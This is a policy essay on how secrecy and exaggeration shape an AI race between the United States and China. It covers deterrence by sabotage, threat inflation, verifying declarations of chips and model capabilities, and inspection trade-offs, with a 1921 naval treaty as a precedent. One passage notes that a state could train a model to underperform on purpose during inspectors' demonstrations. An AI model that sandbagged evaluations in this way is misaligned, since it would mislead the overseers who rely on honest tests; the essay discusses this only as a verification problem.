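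They write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the leader has a strong reason to hide its progress. Suppose the project's success would do a rival 100 units of harm. Carrying out covert sabotage would do the rival 4 units of harm and have a 40% chance of stopping the project. Bombing would do it 30 units of harm, because it might start a war, and have an 80% chance. With these invented numbers, the rival should do nothing if it thinks the project has less than a 10% chance of success, use sabotage between 10% and 65%, and bomb above 65%. A boast that raises the rival's estimate from 5% to 20% would make sabotage its best option, even if the project was never going to work.

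For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build AI at least as capable as people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily spot the main site and that China wouldn't wait for the project to succeed.

But a state may also want to be open about projects that don't threaten anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services, and suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it complies. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. If harmless projects usually accepted inspection, rivals would become more suspicious of those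 that refused, much as in the unravelling argument.

### Can rivals see enough to know when to attack?

MAIM depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, and several critics doubt that they would. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes and answers their objections. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can't observe one another's AI development well and that a sudden advance might surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. David Abecassis argues that once AI systems take over AI research, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond.

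Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, not just of MAIM. They add that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, and that states could use this time, and the threat of sabotage, to push each other towards inspections. If a rival refused and fortified its project, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

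The first part of this reply is a convincing defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It is weaker as an argument that MAIM would work, since a rival can't sabotage a project it hasn't found.

The argument about refusal is weaker, because a state that obstructs inspectors may have almost nothing left to hide, as was true of Iraq. A state might also fortify a data centre to keep out thieves, or refuse inspection to protect an unrelated military secret.

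Rehman et al. and Abecassis also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A government that gives up its project loses it for certain, so it may as well continue and risk losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could still slow such a state down, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Slowing a state down is a smaller benefit than deterring it, and the state could also respond by spending more on secrecy.

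*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks may not destroy the project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either power starting a war over something that looks harmless, but they might take the risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In that case, the evidence that made a state's claim of success believable would also remove one of its rival's main reasons for restraint.

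### How doubt affects the decision to attack

A leading state that can't hide its AI project could try to convince rivals that it won't misuse the result. Patell and Guest think this would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against that rival. They think reassurance is more feasible under realistic conditions, because a rival may doubt that AI can give any state such power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

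Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of that threat, and it puts each of the three conditions at 50%, given the ones before it. The overall chance is 12.5%, so it attacks. If American promises lower its estimate of the third condition, hostile intent, from 50% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5% and it does not attack. But if an American boast has already made it certain of the first two conditions, the promises would have to lower that estimate from 50% to 10% or less. A government that exaggerates its AI therefore needs more convincing reassurances to prevent an attack.

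Doubt protects a state that really is close to a breakthrough, because a fully informed rival would be more alarmed, but a state with a weak project would be safer if its rival knew the truth. Doubt can also mislead a state about who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

Patell and Guest suggest tighter congressional oversight of special access programmes that develop weapons with AI, so that rivals would worry less about what those programmes contained. But they warn that the new rules could themselves signal that such weapons were coming. A private company's boast to investors may also alarm a foreign government, even if Washington has no part in the project. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players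 at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

Uncertainty may also make it easier for states to agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a moratorium on superintelligence is stable in more circumstances when states are less sure how far apart they are. The paper's own model has two players who each choose once, and it doesn't include this uncertainty.

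### How far behind is China, and who says so?

Public estimates, such as those reported by The Cipher Brief, put open Chinese models only three to seven months behind the best American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of MAIM's critics, also thought in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart.

A lag of a few months can sound trivial or serious, depending on whether it is described in time or in what the models can do. If the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, a model three months behind could complete tasks about 64% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind only about 36% as long. Wildeford and Delaney cite the small gap as a reason to doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja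 answer that a country which automated AI research first might turn a short lead into an enormous one. They disagree about whether a lead would be decisive, which measuring the present gap can't settle.

Public comparisons are also weak evidence about classified systems, because they mostly cover models that outsiders can test. Suppose that Chinese models appear five months after equivalent American ones. If American developers keep their models secret for four months before release and Chinese developers for only one, the real gap is eight months. If those delays are reversed, the real gap is two months. Neither figure measures how well a military version works with classified data. Outsiders cannot infer from China's shortage of advanced chips that it has no secret project.

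Threat inflation, which means people on one's own side overstating a rival's strength, is easy when nobody can check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that AI companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, said that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that democracies need to develop the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. The companies would benefit from lighter rules and more government support, much as the US Air Force and the makers of the Atlas missile benefited from the missile gap. Their interest is a reason to check what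 they say about rivals, though it could still be true.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that policymakers should beware of claims about new arms races. The missile gap and the fear of a German atomic bomb both support their warning. During the missile gap, Americans thought they were behind, whereas Donald Trump now says that the United States is leading China and everyone else. Policymakers should therefore watch for claims that China is closer behind than it really is. In the most decisive version of the race model, a leader that thinks its rival is just behind takes far more risk than one that knows it has a comfortable lead.

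There is good evidence that China is competing with the United States in AI. Its models are close to the American ones, Xi Jinping has called for self-reliance in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably assume that Chinese analysts understand AI's strategic importance as well as American ones do. But a country can compete hard for better chips, products and weapons without rushing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They base this on public evidence, so they could be wrong if China has a secret programme.

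Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A government that accepts these payoffs should race even if it is sure that its rival won't.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing makes disasters more likely even for the winner. Suppose this danger reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. Each government should now race if it thinks the probability that the other is racing is more than one in three, and otherwise hold back. If inflated reports raise Washington's estimate of that probability from 20% to 40%, it should start to race. Beijing would then have good evidence that Washington was racing and could start racing too, which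 would make the reports true.

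## How would hiding and exaggerating spoil declarations about AI?

If the United States and China had to declare what AI they held, each could check its own side's alarming reports about the other against the other's declaration. But a state that had already hidden its best system, or boasted of one that doesn't work, would have to admit the deception or repeat it in its declaration. The agreement may also give states new reasons to lie, because the limits they must obey depend on what they declare.

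A state can use a declaration to mislead others in four ways. It can leave out a data centre or a model. It can overstate its baseline to raise the limit that the agreement calculates from it. It can claim a capability it lacks, to impress rivals or allies. Or it can declare nothing false but leave a rival's overestimate uncorrected. The table shows what a state gains from each under different agreements.

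| | Ban | Freeze | Proportional cut | Reporting duty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things out | Keeps whatever it hides | Nothing at first, but the hidden part can grow | Avoids part of the cut | Keeps a surprise for wartime |
| Overstate the baseline | Nothing, since the limit is zero | Room to grow | A smaller real cut | Nothing, since there is no limit |
| Claim a capability to impress | A better price for giving it up, if it makes the claim before the ban | A higher permitted level, and perhaps deterrence | More to trade away | Deterrence or prestige |
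| Leave an overestimate uncorrected | Perhaps some deterrence, at the risk of an accusation of cheating | A looser limit, if negotiators use the rival's figure | A smaller real cut, if they use the rival's figure | Deterrence without a false statement |

Boasting of an AI system that doesn't exist can hurt a state if it later joins a ban, because the other parties will want to see the system dismantled. The state can't show them that, and they may conclude that it has hidden the system. Iraq had the same difficulty with weapons it really had destroyed, and other governments didn't believe its true denials.

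### How the depth of the cut changes the lie

Suppose a state has 100 units of something that an agreement limits, such as racks of AI chips, and declares 150. A freeze at the declared level lets it grow by half. A 50% cut sets its limit at 75, when an honest state would have to come down to 50. The state could also lie in the other direction, by hiding 50 racks and declaring the other 50. Under a freeze it would then have 100 racks, the same as an honest state. Under a 50% cut it would give up 25 and keep 75, so at that depth the two lies are worth the same. In general:

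gain from overstating = (1 − cut) × units invented

gain from hiding = cut × units hidden

A freeze is a cut of 0% and a ban is a cut of 100%. With a 20% cut, a state gains 40 racks by inventing 50 and only 10 by hiding 50. With an 80% cut, it gains 10 by inventing 50 and 40 by hiding 50. Negotiators should therefore worry more about inflated baselines when cuts are shallow, and more about hidden stocks when cuts are deep. The formulas assume that the state can afford to build up to its inflated limit, and that hidden racks are as useful as open ones. Hidden racks are probably slightly less useful, because the state has to power and cool them without attracting attention.

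Exaggerating under a freeze becomes awkward if deep cuts follow. If a state with 100 racks declares 150 and the limit later falls to 30, inspectors will expect it to destroy 120. Unless it has built the missing racks in the meantime, it can destroy only 70 and show them 30, and it will have to explain where the other 50 are. Negotiators can make this problem arise sooner by requiring each state to destroy half of its declared stock in front of inspectors and by forbidding replacements. The exaggerator would then have to destroy 75 racks, leaving it with 25, half of what an honest state with 100 racks would keep.

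Inspectors can also ask to see the racks. If a list has 150 entries and 50 are invented, the chance that ten entries picked at random all exist is about 1.5%. So for chips, a modest inspection is enough to stop a state from inflating its baseline.

Inspectors cannot check a claimed capability by counting objects. Suppose an agreement froze the test score of each state's best hacking model at the level the state declared, and a state whose model scores 40 declared 60. It could raise the model's score by half and stay within the limit. Inspectors visiting its data centre would see nothing wrong, because the same servers could run a model that scores 40 or one that scores 60. They would have to test the model, and the state could refuse by saying that a test would reveal its methods.

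### Had Japan finished the *Mutsu*?

Governments disputed a baseline at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922. On the first day, 12 November, Charles Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that the main naval powers scrap all their new construction and build no capital ships, the largest warships of the time, for ten years. His plan would have scrapped the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which he said had only been launched. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already taken it into service. *The Naval Ratio*, a press report from 19 November held by Papers Past, covers the controversy.

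The Japanese claim was plausible. In February 1921 the British government told Parliament that Japan would probably complete the *Mutsu* in the middle of that year, according to Hansard (1921). Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* says that Japan commissioned the ship only weeks before Hughes listed it for scrapping, but that workers were still fitting it out when the conference met. The naval history site Navy General Board counts it among the ships still under construction. Nobody doubted that the *Mutsu* existed, but its survival under Hughes's plan depended on whether a ship that was in service but perhaps unfinished counted as complete.

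Some of Japan's reasons for insisting had little to do with the state of the ship. Schoolchildren had given money towards it, and Admiral Kato, the chief Japanese delegate, pleaded for it because of strong feeling in Japan, according to a December report in Papers Past.

Japan kept the *Mutsu* but had to make concessions to its rivals. Hughes's plan would have left the United States, Britain and Japan with one recently completed capital ship each. With the *Mutsu*, Japan would have two ships designed using the lessons of the 1916 battle of Jutland. Hughes told Kato and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that the Americans and British would then "have to build". According to the official statement in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable.

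The final treaty (FCDO, 1924) let the United States complete two additional modern battleships in exchange for scrapping two older ones. Britain had no comparable ships to finish, so it was allowed to build two new ones in exchange for scrapping four older ones. According to Hansard (1922), the British government said it had "no alternative" if the agreed ratios were to survive. The United States and Britain therefore ended up with three of the newest ships each and Japan with two, instead of one each, counting Britain's *Hood*, which was only partly a post-Jutland design. Japan kept the ship it wanted, but its share of the newest ships fell from a third to a quarter.

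Britain's own figures are a better example of an inflated baseline. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain formalised its orders for four huge new ships, the G3s, a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain with. The Treasury had no intention of paying for them. The conference still counted the G3s in the tonnage Britain was giving up. Balfour couldn't get permission to build any G3s, but he did get permission for two smaller ships, and Britain was the only country allowed to start new ships during the building holiday.

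A state could do the same with AI by ordering data centres that it doesn't mean to build, or by rushing a half-tested model into service just before talks begin. Negotiators can guard against this by counting only what inspectors can see working, and by setting a counting date earlier than the day they announce the talks. They also have to define "in service" more carefully for a model than Hughes did for a battleship, because an engineer can switch a model on for one user in an afternoon.

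The treaty needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the great powers limited capital ships in these years, but not armies or air forces, because spies could reliably tell who was building a battleship. They expect cyber weapons of similar military importance to be harder to limit because, unlike battleships, they aren't large objects that look different from anything civilian.

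### "At least" is easier to prove than "at most"

Inspectors can check whether a claim is exaggerated by asking for a demonstration. If a state declares that its model can carry out a long attack on a practice network, it can run the model on that network while inspectors watch. If the attack succeeds, they know the model is at least that capable.

No demonstration can show that a state has nothing better. The state may keep a stronger model in another building, or it may have trained the model it demonstrates to underperform. Even an honest state may not know its model's limit, because the same model often does better with different tools or instructions. Accurate results also soon go out of date. Within weeks of the first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer version completed one simulated attack twice as often.

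This makes an honest state with a weak programme harder to believe than one with a strong programme, which can demonstrate what it has. The weak state can only say that it has no more than it has shown, and a state with a secret model would say the same. A rival that overestimates the weak state may therefore go on doing so even when that state wants to correct the mistake.

To find concealed systems, other parties have to look for what a hidden project needs. They can compare a state's declared chips with what chipmakers sold it, and its declared computing with the power its data centres draw. They can watch for researchers who stop publishing or disappear from their old jobs. Their intelligence services can try to intercept messages or recruit an insider.

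Several weak searches together can be fairly strong. Suppose the search through chips has a 40% chance of finding a hidden project, the search through power 30%, staff 20% and intelligence 30%. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 76%. A government that thought a hidden project 20% likely would lower that to about 6% if all four searches found nothing. But a state that ran a small project in an existing data centre, with staff who already did secret work, would escape most of these searches at once, so four clean results might be little stronger evidence than one.

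### Inspections that reassure and inspections that expose

Even if inspectors could find everything, a state might have a good reason to keep them out. An inspector who comes to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to bomb it. Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement must therefore meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that the monitoring side doesn't learn so much that it would do better to attack or to build up its own forces.

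A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates the first requirement. Suppose a secret weapons project costs a state 5 a year, has a 10% chance of success in any year, and would be worth 300 if it succeeded. A year of cheating then has an expected gain of 25. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 50 to the state, and that the state loses this value if its rival discovers the project. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of exposure is at least 50%. In the model, a successful project is always exposed, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so monitors have to catch about 44% of the projects that haven't yet succeeded. If success were worth only 200, catching about 22% would be enough.

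The second requirement sets an upper limit on inspections. There is room for an agreement if the state could safely admit inspectors who would catch 60% of projects, but not if the most it could safely allow is 30%, because the rival would want at least 44%. Spies and satellites can sometimes detect enough projects by themselves, so that the state needn't admit anyone.

Coe and Vaynman find that the temptation to cheat can't prevent an agreement by itself. Agreements fail because inspectors also see things other than cheating. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that worked, no matter how decisive the forbidden weapon was.

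Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure Germany stayed weaker. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the Americans would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The cases are persuasive, but officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors might see too much, so their stated fears aren't perfect evidence of what stopped it.

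By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI arms control should be very difficult. They expect the trade-off between verification and security to be worse when a capability is small, quick to produce at many sites, similar to something civilian, or kept near other secrets. A model is a file that its owner can copy overnight, it runs on the same chips as civilian services, and the data centre that holds a military model may also hold intelligence reports. Inspections are also riskier for a closed society than for one whose press already reports on its economy and armed forces. An agreement with identical inspection rules for the United States and China could therefore expose more of China's secrets.

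### Would a superintelligence project be easier to inspect?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they think states could agree not to build superintelligence and could check each other without revealing much. They rely on Vaynman and Volpe (2023), who argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control for a technology with both military and civilian uses depends on how easily outsiders can tell those uses apart and how far the technology has spread through a country's economy and armed forces.

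Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do well on both counts. With current methods it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, so looking for them would reveal nothing new. Nobody would yet depend on the unfinished system. A state could protect its other secrets by running military AI away from the training site.

They add that the checks needn't be very reliable, because each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

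That conclusion depends on the low value of racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman justify by the danger of war, of losing control of the system, and of tyranny at home. A government confident of avoiding all three might put the value at 9 instead of 2, and would then need to be more than 50% sure of its rival. The governments most inclined to race are probably the ones with this confidence, so they would also demand the most intrusive inspections.

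Satellites can find a giant data centre, and a state that agreed to have none would reveal little by letting others look. It is harder to tell what a giant data centre is for, because companies train commercial models on large clusters of the same chips. Inspectors who wanted to know whether a training run was aimed at superintelligence would have to see the code, the data or the results, which are the secrets a rival would most like to copy.

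Keeping military AI in separate buildings would help, but in the United States the military and commercial programmes already overlap. The Pentagon runs commercial models on its secret networks and has considered training copies of them on classified data. An inspector who learned how a company trained its commercial model would also learn something about the military version, wherever the Pentagon kept it.

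Katzke and Futerman acknowledge the other weakness: the project would no longer stand out if engineers learned to spread the training across many smaller sites or to do it with far fewer chips. So the trade-off is probably milder for a ban on enormous training sites than for most AI agreements, but it may become severe again as training methods improve. Their argument gives little reason to expect a milder trade-off for declarations of what a state's models can do.

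### Which remedy catches which lie?

The simplest remedy for an inflated baseline is to have states declare inputs, such as chips, power and data centres, instead of capabilities. Inspectors can count these, so they can catch a false baseline or an empty boast. Declaring inputs also helps a little against omission. If chipmakers' records show that a state bought enough chips for 120 racks and it declares 100, it has to account for the other 20. But inputs are only a rough guide to capability. If better software doubles what each chip can do, a state with 100 racks can double its capability without buying more chips or making a false declaration.

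If an agreement has to cover capabilities, it could give each party the right to demand a demonstration of what another has declared. Demonstrations would expose exaggerated claims, and they work best on a practice network with a tester that both sides trust. They would not reveal capabilities that a state left out of its declaration. Rivals could also use them to study a system they wanted to copy or counter, so each party should probably have only a few requests a year.

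A confidential declaration reduces the temptation to boast, because the neighbours and voters whom a state wants to impress won't read it. It also lets a state with two enemies admit weakness to one without telling the other, if it trusts the reader not to leak. The state could hand over the whole declaration in encrypted form and unlock one entry at a time when inspectors ask, which would keep it from changing the declaration later. The drawback of confidentiality is that journalists, scientists and other governments can't point out what is missing from a declaration they haven't seen.

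States could also declare ranges, for example 80 to 120 racks. This makes honesty less dangerous because an attacker learns less from a range, though it doesn't help detect lies. It may also reduce the harm from openness in the most decisive races, where states cut safety when they learn that they are close. Two states with 100 and 98 racks could both declare 80 to 120 and not learn how close they were. But a range can weaken a limit that depends on it. If a 50% cut is calculated from the top figure, a state with 80 racks could keep 60 instead of 40.

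Omission is the easiest lie for a state to undo, if the agreement allows it. Suppose a state left some racks off its first declaration and thinks it has a 30% chance of being discovered. It would lose 100 if discovered, so its expected loss from staying quiet is 30. If it confesses, it loses 70, because it must give up racks worth 20 and accept a penalty of 50, so it stays quiet. If an amnesty removes the penalty, the state loses only 20 by confessing, which makes confessing the better choice. An amnesty also covers honest mistakes, which a large bureaucracy is sure to make.

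A state that expects an amnesty may hide things first and confess only when inspectors get close. The amnesty should therefore end before the first inspections, or at least not cover a site that inspectors have already asked to visit. It also cannot stop other parties from trusting a state less after each correction, as happened to Iraq.

An uncorrected overestimate is the hardest of the four to deal with, because the state has told no lie. The agreement could require each party to submit its estimates of the others' holdings, and require the others to respond. A state that wanted to keep benefiting from a rival's mistake would then have to lie on the record. But a state that honestly responds that an estimate is too high is claiming to have no more than a certain amount, and the rival will believe this only if inspections and intelligence support it.

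### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Public accounts of it mention no declarations of chips, models or capabilities. In texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, to do so again by or in November, and to have a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the Chinese text calls "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference may mostly reflect Trump's taste in words, but the governments would need to agree on a definition of what a declaration covered.

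In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and China expected to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would fall well short of sharing test results, but it could be useful later, because states can't compare declarations of performance until they agree on how to test it.

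Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Compliance would be very hard to check, since an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Public reports don't make clear whether officials held the separate November exchange that the two governments had promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits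 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel is the closest thing in the dialogue to a declaration. A government that reports that its AI agents have broken into a foreign network reveals that the agents exist and something about what they can do. It has a reason to keep quiet if it thinks the other side hasn't noticed, and a reason to describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called a hotline a possible step in the right direction, but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites his article and quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will sit at each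 end of the line.

The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. If so, a belief that neither government has had to prove helped bring about the talks.
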